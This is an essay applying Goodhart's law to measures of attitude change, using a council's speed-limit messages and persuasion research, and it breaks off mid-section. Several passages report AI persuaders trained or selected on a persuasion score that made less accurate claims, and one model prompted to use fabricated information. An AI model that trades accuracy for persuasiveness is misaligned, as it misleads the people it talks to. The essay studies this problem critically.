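# How Goodhart's law applies to measures of attitude change

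## What attitude change measures and how Goodhart's law applies to it

Attitude change is the shift in how strongly people agree with a position after they read a message about it or talk with someone who argues for it. Political campaigns, researchers and AI developers measure it to learn which messages persuade, and some use the results to choose messages or train systems that write them. Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary economics, is the observation that a statistical measure tends to stop tracking what people wanted it to track once someone uses it as a target. The law applies here whenever the people using the results want something besides attitude change. For example, they may want to give readers good reasons, meaning considerations that are true, relevant and strong enough to support the conclusion, whatever their effect on the reader.

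### How researchers measure attitude change

Researchers usually measure attitude change with a rating scale. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people how much they agreed with a stance on UK policy and averaged their answers to three items scored from 0 to 100. Each person (the receiver) then had a text conversation with a human or AI persuader (the sender) and answered the same items again. The study set the stances in advance, so a positive change always means movement toward the position the sender argued for.

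A before-and-after difference alone would mislead, because people's answers drift for reasons unrelated to persuasion. A control group of receivers therefore chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. A persuader's effect is the difference in final agreement between its receivers and the control group, in percentage points, adjusted for initial agreement. Elite competitive debaters had an effect of 8.3 points, and the AI systems' effect was 4.6 points larger. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had earlier used much the same measure with 76,977 people and 707 political issues.

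Measured attitude change depends on who the receivers are. In the 2025 experiments, the average condition moved participants by 9.4 points but moved those who had initially disagreed by 15.2, so scores for messages tested on different groups are not comparable. The change also fades, and when the 2026 team followed up with its receivers five to ten months later, the AI effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. Attitude change may not carry over to behaviour either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as showing that the two effects can be uncorrelated. Apart from these limits, the calculation does not take into account what moved the receiver, including the quality of the reasons.

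Suppose a town council wants residents to hear the case for a 20 mph limit on residential streets. Its communications team has written 100 short messages in favour. The team shows each message to a separate group of residents and asks them how far they agree with the limit on a scale of 0 to 100. A message's score is its group's average answer minus the average answer of a control group that read about library opening hours. If the control group averages 50 and the readers of message 37 average 57, message 37 scores 7 points. This is the highest score, so the team sends message 37 to every household. The council's goal was to give residents good reasons, but the metric the team used to select the message was measured attitude change.

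Real campaigns work this way. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which 51 US campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 respondents. That is about four advertisements per experiment, so the selection is much weaker than it would be among 100. There is a decent case for such testing. According to the summary in the Berkman Klein Center's *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024), it is hard to predict which advertisements will persuade, and experiments help campaigns find out.

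### Goodhart's law and its four varieties

The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated the law in a paper on UK monetary management for a Sydney conference in July 1975. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The Reserve Bank of Australia published the paper in a volume the following year.

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment nonprofit, later proposed that such a collapse can happen in at least four ways. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes all four in the same formal setting. A system has possible states *s*, and each state has a true value *G(s)*, the goal, and a measured value *M(s)*, the metric. The person in charge can observe only the metric, and permits only states where *M(s)* is at least some threshold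 *c*. In the council's case, a state is a message, and choosing only the top scorer amounts to setting *c* so high that one message passes.

Regressional failure means that selecting on an imperfect metric also selects for whatever else raises the metric, including chance. The simplest model is *M = G + noise*. A message with a very high *M* probably has both a high *G* and a lot of positive noise, so its *G* will predictably be lower than its *M*. Message 37 may have scored highest partly because its reasons are decent and partly because its group happened to include receptive residents. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that every inexact metric has this problem. The failure is mild, though, because under this model the top-scoring message is still the team's best choice.

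Extremal failure occurs when strong selection reaches cases where the usual relation between metric and goal no longer holds. The evaluator may have learned the relation from too narrow a range of cases, or the relation itself may change past some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads low in winds above its design limit. MIRI's *New paper*, the post that announced the article, gives an example from basketball. Height helps a player, but the tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Among ordinary messages about the speed limit, those with more facts may also give better reasons and score higher, while the highest-scoring message contains forty figures that no resident could weigh.

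Causal failure occurs when someone raises the metric in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare it to carrying an umbrella to make it rain. The council's team makes this mistake when it notices that long messages score well and pads message 12 from 80 words to 300, which raises its score without adding a reason. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several types of causal failure by where in the causal chain the person intervenes.

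Adversarial failure occurs when an agent whose aims differ from the evaluator's exploits the evaluator's use of the metric. For example, if the council pays an outside consultancy for every message that reaches the shortlist, the consultancy can learn how the team scores messages and write messages to score well on the scale. The agent may already have had different aims, or the evaluator's payment may have created them.

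How much these failures matter depends on selection strength, meaning how hard someone optimises the metric, for instance by comparing more candidates or training a model for longer. Demski and Garrabrant suggest on theoretical grounds that, as optimisation grows stronger, regressional failure tends to appear first, followed in rough order by causal, extremal and adversarial failure. But a team that pads its messages can run into causal failure when comparing only two candidates.

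### Choosing a message and changing one

Choosing among the 100 messages changes none of them, whereas padding message 12 creates a new one. The online essay *Selection vs Control* describes selection as a choice between explicitly given possibilities, with a filter as its most basic case. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, regressional and extremal failure require only selection pressure, while causal failure requires an intervention, an action that changes the things being measured.

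Suppose that, among the council's 100 messages, the longer ones contain better reasons because the writers who had researched road safety had more to write. A team that selects long messages will then get better reasons on average. But if the team orders every writer to produce 300 words, length depends on the order rather than on research, and the correlation between length and better reasons disappears.

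Length and a confident tone are cues here, meaning features of a message that can persuade without being reasons for its conclusion. If message 37 was already confident when it arrived and won partly because of that, the failure is regressional or extremal in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, since confidence is an extra cause of the score that the team ignored. If the team saw the scores and then made message 37 more confident, the failure is causal. An auditor can usually tell which occurred by checking whether the message had its present form before anyone used the scores to revise it.

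AI systems somewhat blur the line between selecting replies and rewriting them to raise a score. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model, a model that predicts the metric, on 56,283 earlier conversations. At each turn of a new conversation, the persuading system generated 12 or 20 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted score. This method, called best-of-*n*, is selection because the candidates exist before the reward model scores them. Among open-source models with ordinary chat training, it raised persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The drop is small and accuracy is only one ingredient of good reasons, but accuracy fell even though nobody rewrote a reply to raise its score.

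Fine-tuning is closer to intervention than to selection, because it changes what the model writes. When the researchers fine-tuned the same models on the most persuasive earlier conversations, accuracy rose by 4.89 points and persuasion barely changed. So intervention doesn't necessarily do more damage than selection, and the two need different checks.

### Bias exploitation, and what it is not

Some attitude change is what a council that wants good reasons should hope for. The warranted change is the shift that the reasons given would justify in a receiver who weighed them correctly. If the reasons in message 37 warrant 3 points and the message scores 7, the other 4 points remain unexplained.

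One possible explanation is bias exploitation, which is attitude change beyond what the reasons warrant, produced by a predictable error in how receivers weigh information. For example, message 37 might tell the true, detailed story of a named child who was injured, and residents might take it as evidence of how common such injuries are. Most readers err in the same direction, so a sender could exploit the error deliberately, and a selection process could exploit it without anyone intending to.

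Luck also produces excess points. Testing the message on new residents removes these, but not the points that come from a shared error in weighing.

Falsehood is harder to separate, because someone can weigh false evidence correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. A resident could do this with an invented figure for accidents in a neighbouring town if they had no means of checking it. If the figure were obviously absurd and residents believed it anyway, they would also be making an error of weighing. Receivers in the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues were poor at spotting inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with receivers' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Receivers therefore do little to screen out false claims under selection on attitude change. But false claims are not necessarily more persuasive.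 In the 2025 experiments, one model that was explicitly told to use fabricated information made more inaccurate claims than it did under the standard information prompt, by 2.51 points, and was no more persuasive.

It is hard to say whether persuading people with a large number of claims exploits a bias. In the 2026 study, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The researchers list three possible explanations that their data cannot distinguish. Each claim may add a little, more claims may make it more likely that a given receiver hears an argument they find convincing, or receivers may treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Only the last is plainly bias exploitation. Under the other two, much of the attitude change could be warranted, provided the claims are true and relevant.

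Coercion can change a rating without changing the attitude behind it. Council tenants who believe their landlord will see the survey may tick 80 even though their opinion is the same as before. They are responding to a threat, and giving in to a threat can be sensible. Luck, falsehood and coercion all put the wrong message at the top of the list, so an evaluator has reason to worry about each, but finding one of them is not evidence that the sender exploited a bias.

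### Whose goal is at stake

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the relation between the metric and "a goal which the optimizer intends". By this definition, a campaign that wants only attitude change, and picks the message that produces the most of it, suffers no Goodhart failure if the message turns out to give no reasons. Giving reasons was not part of the campaign's goal. Chance may still have inflated the message's score, which the campaign may regret.

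Goodhart's law therefore applies only if somebody wanted good reasons and accepted attitude change as a stand-in for them. That could be an evaluator such as the council, or an AI developer who wants political conversations to leave users better informed and trains on persuasion data because such data are easy to collect. It could also be the public, though less clearly, since residents seldom choose the metric. If a campaign that never cared about reasons misleads residents, they have a complaint against the campaign, but on a strict reading this is a conflict of interests that Goodhart's law does not help explain.

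The same campaign can still be part of someone else's Goodhart failure. If it submits messages to a council that ranks them by attitude change, the campaign is an agent whose aims differ from the council's, and the failure is adversarial for the council. An auditor should record whose goal is in question before classifying a case, and needs a way to score reasons that does not rely on the attitude data.

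### Objections to the taxonomy

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) still uses the four varieties to distinguish harmless drift in a proxy from optimisation that exploits the gap between the proxy and its target. The most direct criticism of the varieties is in a forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*.

In a post, one critic objects that regressional failure is not what Goodhart's law meant. Suppose a metric correlates imperfectly with the goal, but a higher score still means a better candidate on average. Selecting on it yields less than perfect results, but no regularity has collapsed, because the metric was imperfect to begin with and gets no worse at the top of the range. The critic would prefer to reserve Goodhart's name for failures beyond this unavoidable error. The critic had also earlier called the "adversarial" category too broad to be of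 much use. The post instead calls it a good category to have, though extremely broad compared with the others, and tentatively divides it by the different ways of getting an agent's incentives wrong, from badly shaped rewards to false reporting.

Goodhart's 1975 wording supports the critic's argument about regressional failure. The category is still worth keeping, because a team that measures 7 points for its top message and expects 7 points from the town will be disappointed, whatever the mistake is called. On breadth, David Manheim replied under the post that the 2018 article had described the adversarial variety as less clear than the others and in need of more work. His later view is that every failure involving several agents is one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. This concedes a good deal to the critic, because it makes "adversarial" a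 label for who caused the failure, while the other three labels describe how the metric and the goal diverged.

The varieties often occur together, as Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge, and a single message can involve several. Distinguishing them matters because they need different corrections, and Demski and Garrabrant warn against assuming that a fix for some will fix them all. Retesting message 37 on a new group of residents will expose a lucky score, but it won't correct for padding, which works just as well on the second group, or for a consultancy that has learned how the council scores messages.

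## Scoring good reasons separately from their effect

A score for good reasons would be circular if it relied on the attitude data. If the council's team calls message 37 its strongest argument because it shifted residents' attitudes by 7 points, the team has only restated that result.

### The circular definition of a strong argument

Persuasion researchers worked with such a definition for decades. The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model holds that people who are motivated and able to think about a message weigh its arguments, while others rely on shortcuts such as trusting an authority. The model predicts that strong arguments will persuade careful readers more than weak ones. To test this, researchers needed arguments of both kinds, and *The good, the bad and the persuasive* (Sorm, 2010) describes how they obtained them. They wrote arguments that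 seemed strong or weak to them and asked participants to rate how persuasive each one was. They put the arguments on which everyone agreed into messages, and new participants wrote down their thoughts while reading. A message counted as strong if most of these thoughts were favourable and as weak if most were unfavourable.

A strong message is defined as one to which careful readers respond well, so the prediction that strong arguments will have an advantage among careful readers can't fail. Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, compared the result in 1990 to the news that "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried." He pointed out that if strong arguments had shown no such advantage, researchers would have concluded that something was wrong with their materials and kept the model.

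O'Keefe suggested scoring the same arguments by an independent standard. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (Van Enschot-van Dijk, Hustinx and Hoeken, 2002) did this for 18 arguments that Petty and Cacioppo had used, all in favour of an exam that students would have to pass to graduate. Two judges sorted the arguments by type and answered a list of critical questions for each type. For example, if an argument credited harder work by students for a rise in grades, the judges asked whether anything else could explain the rise. About 90 percent of the answers were favourable for the nine arguments labelled strong, and 71 percent for the nine labelled weak. In this case, the arguments that did better in the pretest were also better by the independent standard, but the pretest alone could not have shown that.

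Other pretests did worse. In *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality*, Hoeken, Hornikx and Linders (2020) examined the weak arguments in published studies. They found that some described consequences irrelevant to the participants, while others described undesirable consequences, which made them arguments against the proposal. One of Petty and Cacioppo's weak arguments for the exam was that it would make students more anxious. Someone who rejects the exam after reading this has responded sensibly, but hasn't shown that they can tell good evidence from bad.

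Hahn (2020), in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, objects that a pretest establishes that some group found an argument strong, but the evaluator needs to know whether the group was right. The same objection applies to asking residents to rate the strength of a message's reasons. Hornikx, Weerman and Hoeken (2022), in *An exploratory test of an intuitive evaluation method of perceived argument strength*, found that such ratings predicted well whether people accepted a claim, and also responded to real differences in quality. The second result is encouraging, but a rating that predicts persuasion well may also contain the errors in weighing reasons that the evaluator is trying to detect.

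### Accuracy and argument criteria

The simplest independent score is accuracy. The evaluator lists the checkable claims in a message, compares each with the evidence, and records the share that are accurate, as Hackenburg and colleagues did for their AI persuaders. This would catch an invented accident figure but not a claim that is accurate and irrelevant. In one of Hahn's examples, a voter supports a candidate because her name has six letters, and the letter count may be correct.

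Accuracy scores also don't detect when true facts are selected to mislead. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, describes a historian who defends a favourite figure by choosing only the facts that flatter him. McKenna calls the historian manipulative, even though every sentence could pass a fact-check. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, cite the selective use of facts as a case where there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation. They add that falsity is hard to determine, because the accepted status of many claims has changed or is still in dispute.

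The philosophers Anthony Blair and Ralph Johnson offer broader criteria for arguments, requiring reasons to be acceptable, relevant and sufficient. Suppose a message says that injuries fell in a neighbouring town after it adopted a 20 mph limit. A rater would ask whether this is true, whether that town's streets resemble the council's, and whether one town is enough evidence. Hoffmann and Catrambone extend the test to eight criteria, but aim only to identify arguments that are objectively bad.

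A rater can't use these criteria to measure how much weight a reason deserves. Sufficiency requires a judgement of weight, but two raters can disagree about the neighbouring town without either misapplying the criterion. Hahn finds the same gap in older standards. "This drug is safe, because trials found no side effects" is logically invalid whether there was one trial or fifty, so validity can't be what makes fifty better. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme divides an argument into a claim, data, a warrant that connects them, and several other parts, but Hahn shows that a nonsense argument can have all of these parts. Some theorists instead judge arguments by the rules of fair debate. They fault "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" for shifting the burden of proof, but the argument about the drug has the same form and can be a good one.

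### Working out the warranted change

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford proposed treating an argument as evidence and calculating how far it should move someone's belief. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which combines a person's earlier degree of belief in a claim *C* with new evidence *e*:

P(C|e) = P(e|C) × P(C) / [P(e|C) × P(C) + P(e|not C) × P(not C)]

Here P(C) is the prior, the degree of belief before the argument, and P(C|e) is the degree of belief that the evidence justifies. The strength of the evidence is measured by the likelihood ratio, P(e|C) / P(e|not C), which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The arithmetic is easier with odds, because the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

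Suppose a resident thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a 20 mph limit would reduce injuries in the town. She then reads about the fall in injuries in the neighbouring town, and such a fall is three times as likely if limits work as if they don't. Multiplying her original odds of 30 to 70 by three gives 90 to 70, and 90 out of 160 is about 56 percent, so the evidence warrants a rise of 26 points. If she moves to 70 percent, she has moved 40 points, which is 14 too many. She has treated the evidence as about 5.4 times as likely if the claim is true, when the correct figure was three.

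The same evidence warrants different changes in people who start with different beliefs. A resident who starts at 5 percent should move by about 9 points, and one who starts at 70 percent by about 18. The same message can therefore score differently with two audiences even if both weigh it perfectly.

To calculate the likelihood ratio, the evaluator must also ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. In Hahn's example, "no side effects have been found in clinical trials" is worthless if nobody has run a trial, because the statement would be just as true of a dangerous drug. Asking this also helps the evaluator spot slanted selection. If a campaign searched forty towns for one where injuries had fallen, it would probably have found one whether or not limits work, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. A resident who doesn't know about the search may still reasonably use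 a ratio of three, and the campaign is then at fault.

Hahn defends the benchmark by arguing that someone who wants accurate beliefs does best by updating in this way, if error is measured as squared distance from the truth. She acknowledges that probability theory, like logic, can show whether beliefs are consistent but not whether the premises are true. The evaluator therefore still has to check the facts.

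The likelihood ratio is also a judgement, and it heavily affects the result. With a ratio of two the resident should end at 46 percent, and with a ratio of five at 68 percent. If sensible raters choose ratios anywhere between two and five, her 70 percent is only 2 points above the highest estimate, and the 14-point excess looks much less secure. Reporting a range and treating only movement beyond its upper end as unwarranted is safer. An evaluator also shouldn't multiply the ratios of several reasons unless the reasons are independent. Three newspaper reports of the same study, for example, are roughly one piece of evidence.

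An agreement scale also does not measure probability. McKenna explains that psychologists think of an attitude as resting on some mix of beliefs, feelings and past behaviour. A resident's support for the speed limit depends partly on how much she values a shorter drive, which a likelihood ratio cannot determine. The council could ask residents both how likely they think the limit is to reduce injuries and how much they agree with it, and apply the benchmark only to the first answer.

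Each of the three scores covers something the others miss, so an evaluator can use them in turn. Raters first check the facts, then discard irrelevant ones, and then estimate a range of likelihood ratios for what remains. They should not see the attitude results beforehand, since knowing that a message persuaded people makes its reasons look better.

### Why measuring attitude change perfectly would not help

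Even if the council could measure every resident's attitude without error, and no group scored well by luck, its metric would still target the wrong thing. It rewards only movement toward the sender's position, but good reasons sometimes warrant no movement or movement away from that position.

O'Keefe (2006), in *Normatively Responsible Advocacy*, cites evidence that people overestimate the dangers of smoking, and that those who think the risk is greater are less likely to smoke. Accurate figures could therefore make smoking more attractive to people who overestimate the risk. An anti-smoking campaign that chose messages by how much they turned attitudes against smoking would drop the message with the accurate figures, and would do so more reliably if it measured attitudes better.

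The council could face a milder version of this problem. One message reports only the neighbouring town, where injuries fell. Another adds a second town where they didn't, which is equally strong evidence in the other direction. For the resident who starts at 30 percent, the first message warrants a rise of 26 points and the second warrants none. The one-sided message would score higher on attitude change even if every resident weighed both messages correctly, without any noise or bias.

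The metric can also differ between two messages that give the same reason. O'Keefe reports that people judge a surgical procedure more favourably when they read that 90 percent of patients survive than when they read that 10 percent die. Unless the choice of wording is itself informative, both descriptions warrant the same change in attitude, so at least one group of readers has weighed the information wrongly. Even a perfect measurement would record this difference, and a surgeon who used it to choose between the messages would pick the survival figure.

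A better metric would be the distance between what receivers end up believing and what the evidence warrants. The resident who moved from 30 to 70 percent finished 14 points above the warranted belief, but she would have been 26 points below it if she had ignored the message. By this standard the message helped her, even though she overreacted to it. The evaluator should record the direction of the error as well as its size, because a sender who exploits a bias would tend to push people past the warranted belief in the direction the sender favors.

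### How far better arguments persuade in ordinary messages

Attitude change is a tempting proxy for good reasons because the two tend to go together. Selecting for attitude change can break that relation. If the two had been unrelated, attitude change would have been a poor metric from the start.

O'Keefe (2002), in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, brings together his reviews of experiments on whether good argumentative practice makes messages more persuasive. Each experiment compared messages that differed mainly in one feature of good practice, and the reviews averaged the correlations between that feature and persuasion.

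| Feature of the message | Studies | Average correlation with persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| States its conclusion explicitly | 17 | .10 |
| States a more specific conclusion | 18 | .10 |
| Names the sources of its information | 13 | .07 |
| Sets out its supporting arguments more fully | 18 | .14 |
| Refutes opposing arguments instead of ignoring them | 42 | .08 |
| Mentions opposing arguments without refuting them, instead of ignoring them | 65 | −.05 |

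These effects are small but not negligible. In an experiment with two equal groups, a correlation of .10 means the groups' averages differ by about a fifth of a standard deviation. If residents' answers had a standard deviation of 25 points on the council's scale, the difference would be 5 points, which is most of message 37's score.

The features in the table are signs of good practice, but a sender can still state a bad argument in full and name its sources. The last row is also less reassuring than O'Keefe's discussion suggests. Some objections are correct, which complicates his view that mentioning an objection without refuting it is closer to evading the duty to defend one's position. If a council admits that the limit will lengthen some journeys and has no rebuttal, it gives residents a relevant fact, but on these figures it will probably persuade slightly fewer of them.

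Hoeken, Timmers and Schellens (2012), in *Arguing about desirable consequences*, tested the quality of the reasons more directly. They asked 235 people with no training in argumentation theory how far they accepted 30 claims, each supported by an analogy, an authority or an appeal to consequences. The researchers deliberately violated the criteria for each type of argument, so the quality of an argument didn't depend on how readers responded to it. Participants were sensitive to most of the violations, but not all. This fits with interviews by Schellens, Šorm and colleagues, in which people used general criteria from informal logic to explain why one argument was stronger than another.

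But in a second part of their study, Van Enschot-van Dijk and colleagues found that texts with weak support persuaded students about as well as texts with strong support. They gave 60 students in Nijmegen a text in favour of an oral final exam. All the texts promised the same three benefits, but half gave weaker support for them. In one weak version, for instance, grades had risen by 34 percent at a university that introduced the exam, but the university had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period. The result held even among students who had read that the exam would come to their own university the following year.

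With 15 students per version, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as those in O'Keefe's reviews. But the small sample doesn't as easily explain why only 2 of the 302 thoughts the students wrote down after reading mentioned the weaknesses.

The results may be mixed partly because people judge some aspects of an argument better than others. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, argued that earlier experiments had confused how likely a consequence is with how desirable it is. Hoeken, Šorm and Schellens (2014), in *Arguing about the likelihood of consequences*, report that some studies have since found people more sensitive to desirability than to likelihood. The ordinary relation between good reasons and persuasion is therefore probably real but weak, and an evaluator should trust it least when a message promises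 something attractive with little evidence.

### Whether influence without argument can supply reasons

Some messages don't include explicit reasons. If the council's team submits a silent film of traffic outside a primary school, someone has to decide whether the film gives residents a reason for the speed limit or only affects them.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as rational persuasion, and McKenna sets out the dispute. Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas define it as changing someone's attitude only by giving them reasons, which they recognise and act on. Amelia Godber and Gloria Origgi contrast offering facts and evidence directly with appealing to emotions or to cultural or political identity, which they consider non-rational. The best argument for a strict definition is that anyone can check and answer a stated reason, while an emotional appeal is harder to dispute and can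 often be used just as well for a false conclusion. Critics of nudges, which change people's choices by altering the setting in which they choose, have a similar worry. For example, a picture of a fly in a urinal reduces splashing without giving anyone a reason to aim better.

McKenna's best example on the other side is a video that shows conditions inside factory farms with hardly any narration. Viewers who conclude that factory farming is wrong seem to be responding to reasons, as rationally as if they had read them as numbered premises. Neil Levy goes further and argues that nudges themselves can be evidence. An employer that automatically enrols new staff in a pension scheme is implicitly recommending it, and following that recommendation is sensible if the employer is trustworthy. McKenna accepts this for the pension but doubts it for the fly. He also separates the method of persuasion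 from the response to it, so people can change their minds rationally even when the persuader wasn't using rational persuasion.

McKenna has the stronger argument about scoring, as the likelihood ratio shows. Footage of children stepping between moving cars is easier to get if the street is dangerous, so it is evidence of danger, though weaker evidence if the team filmed for a month and kept the worst minute. Sad music can be added to footage of any street, so it is not evidence of danger. Automatic enrolment is evidence about the pension to the extent that the employer would have chosen differently if the scheme were bad. The method works less well for the farm video because its reasons are partly moral, so a rater would have to use the criteria of acceptability, relevance and sufficiency.

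The strict view still has some merit if the council wants more than warranted beliefs. McKenna grants that people who consciously weigh a wide range of reasons are more likely to understand the issue. A council that wants residents to be able to explain and defend their view should therefore test whether they can. A silent film may do badly on that test even if it shifts everyone's attitude by the right amount.

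A confident tone is usually only a cue, but under this approach it can be evidence. If a road engineer sounds sure only when she has good data, her confidence makes her claim more likely to be true. But an AI system's confidence has a likelihood ratio of one if the system would sound equally sure arguing for either side, so it is not evidence for the claim.

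## Regressional failure in choosing the top-scoring message

Message 37, the council's winner with 7 points, probably owes its score partly to good reasons, partly to cues and partly to luck. A simple model shows how much each is likely to contribute.

### Splitting a score into reasons, cues and luck

Write a message's score as the sum of three parts:

S = R + C + E

R is the change that the message's reasons warrant, and C is the change that its cues add because residents mistakenly respond to them. E is sampling error, which arises because the residents who read the message do not perfectly represent the town. A new group of residents would show the same R and C but a different E.

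Suppose that the three parts vary across the 100 messages independently of one another, and that each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) then add up to the variance of the scores:

Var(S) = Var(R) + Var(C) + Var(E)

Now take a message that scores *d* points above the average message. The best straight-line prediction of its reasons from its score has a slope of Cov(R, S) / Var(S), where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. Since R is unrelated to C and E, its covariance with the score is simply Var(R). With normal distributions the straight line also gives the correct average at every score, including the highest. So on average the reasons account for this much of the message's lead:

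*d* × Var(R) / Var(S)

The same argument applies to cues and to error, so each part's expected share of the winner's lead equals its share of the total variance.

The size of the lead depends on how many messages the team compares. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

Suppose the standard deviation is 1.0 point for reasons, 0.5 for cues and 1.5 for sampling error. The variances are 1, 0.25 and 2.25, which sum to 3.5, so the scores have a standard deviation of about 1.9. The winner then leads the average message by about 4.7 points, of which 1.3 come from reasons, 0.3 from cues and 3.0 from sampling error. If the average message scores 2.3, the winner scores 7, as message 37 did.

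The team can reduce the effect of luck by testing each message on more people. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, groups of about 280 residents produce a sampling error of 1.5. Cutting the error to 0.3 takes 25 times as many, or about 6,900 residents per message. The winner's lead would then fall to 2.9 points, but it would be a better message, with 2.2 points of the lead coming from reasons, 0.5 from cues and 0.2 from luck.

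The table gives the winner's expected lead over the average message, in points, for other numbers of messages. All the figures are illustrative, and the parts don't always add up to the lead because of rounding.

| Messages compared | Sampling error | Winner's lead | Reasons | Cues | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 6.1 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 3.9 |
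| 10 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A team that compares 10 messages precisely ends up with reasons as good as those of a team that compares 100 imprecisely, although the second team can report a lead more than twice as large. An auditor therefore shouldn't judge teams by their top scores.

Few councils could run the precise test of 100 messages, which would need about 690,000 residents, but researchers have run tests of that size. *A guide to megastudies* describes one that randomly assigned nearly 700,000 US pharmacy patients to receive either one of 22 text messages about flu vaccination or no message. The study measured whether patients got vaccinated, not their attitudes.

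### Larger samples remove luck but not cues

In the example with 100 messages, reducing the sampling error raised the contribution of cues to the winning message's score from 0.3 points to 0.5, and their share of its lead from 7 percent to 19 percent. A more precise test selects more strongly for both reasons and cues, because attitude data don't show which one caused the change.

The ratio of reasons to cues is four to one in every row of the table, apart from rounding, which matches the ratio of their variances. Comparing more messages or testing them more precisely multiplies both parts by the same factor. Regressional failure therefore predicts some bias exploitation in the winning message, to the extent that its cues work through errors of weighing, but it doesn't predict that the share of bias exploitation will grow as selection gets stronger. If an auditor finds that cues account for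 a growing share of the lasting effect as the team compares more messages, there must be another cause besides regressional failure.

The four-to-one ratio depends on the assumption of independence. If writers with weak reasons compensate with strong cues, giving a correlation of −0.5, the winner has no more cues than the average message. If skilled writers are good at both and the correlation is +0.5, the ratio falls to 2.5 to one. In both cases, the ratio still doesn't change with the number of messages, provided reasons and cues jointly follow a normal distribution.

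If cues vary more than reasons, a strong negative correlation between them can leave the top-scoring message with worse reasons than average. This happens, for example, when the standard deviations are 0.5 for reasons and 1.0 for cues and the correlation is −0.8. The top-scoring message is then no longer the team's best choice, so regressional failure is mild only when cues and reasons are not too strongly negatively correlated.

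With normal distributions, the share of the score due to cues stays constant as selection gets stronger. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, an ignored cause of the metric, such as a cue, only worsens regressional failure if its effects have the same distribution that the evaluator assumed for the error. If a few messages have far stronger cues than a normal distribution would predict, the share can rise with selection, and the failure is extremal.

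The model also covers only the differences between messages. If all 100 messages open with the same frightening photograph, the photograph adds nothing to the variance, and the model can't separate its effect from the rest of the average message's 2.3 points.

### The optimizer's curse

Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse. When several companies bid for an item whose exact value nobody knows, the highest bidder has usually overestimated it. Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own.

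*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and the winner's true value is no higher than that option's. So the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate exceeds its own. Because the estimates are unbiased, the best option's excess averages zero, so the winner's excess averages at least zero. The proof doesn't require normal distributions.

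The expected disappointment grows with the number of options. If all the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normal, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error for three options and 1.54 for ten. It shrinks when the options differ in true value, because an option can then score highest by being better and not only through error, but it shrinks less than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, their article gave an expected disappointment of 0.22. Their 2007 correction raised this to 0.54. In that case the decision maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time. In the council's example the expected disappointment is 3.0 points, or two standard deviations of the error.

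Errors that all the options share do not add to the disappointment. In Smith and Winkler's example, two equally good options are each equally likely to get a high or a low estimate. If the errors are independent, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one estimate is high, so the winner looks too good on average. If the two estimates always err together, the chance is 50 percent and the overestimate disappears. The council's 100 messages share one control group, so an unusually hostile control group would raise every score by the same amount without changing their ranking.

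### How much real messages differ

Luck mostly determines which message scores highest when the true differences between messages are small compared with the sampling error. The best evidence on the size of these differences comes from the archive of campaign experiments that Hewitt and colleagues analysed. They used the group sizes to work out how much the scores should vary by chance, and attributed the remaining variation to true differences between advertisements.

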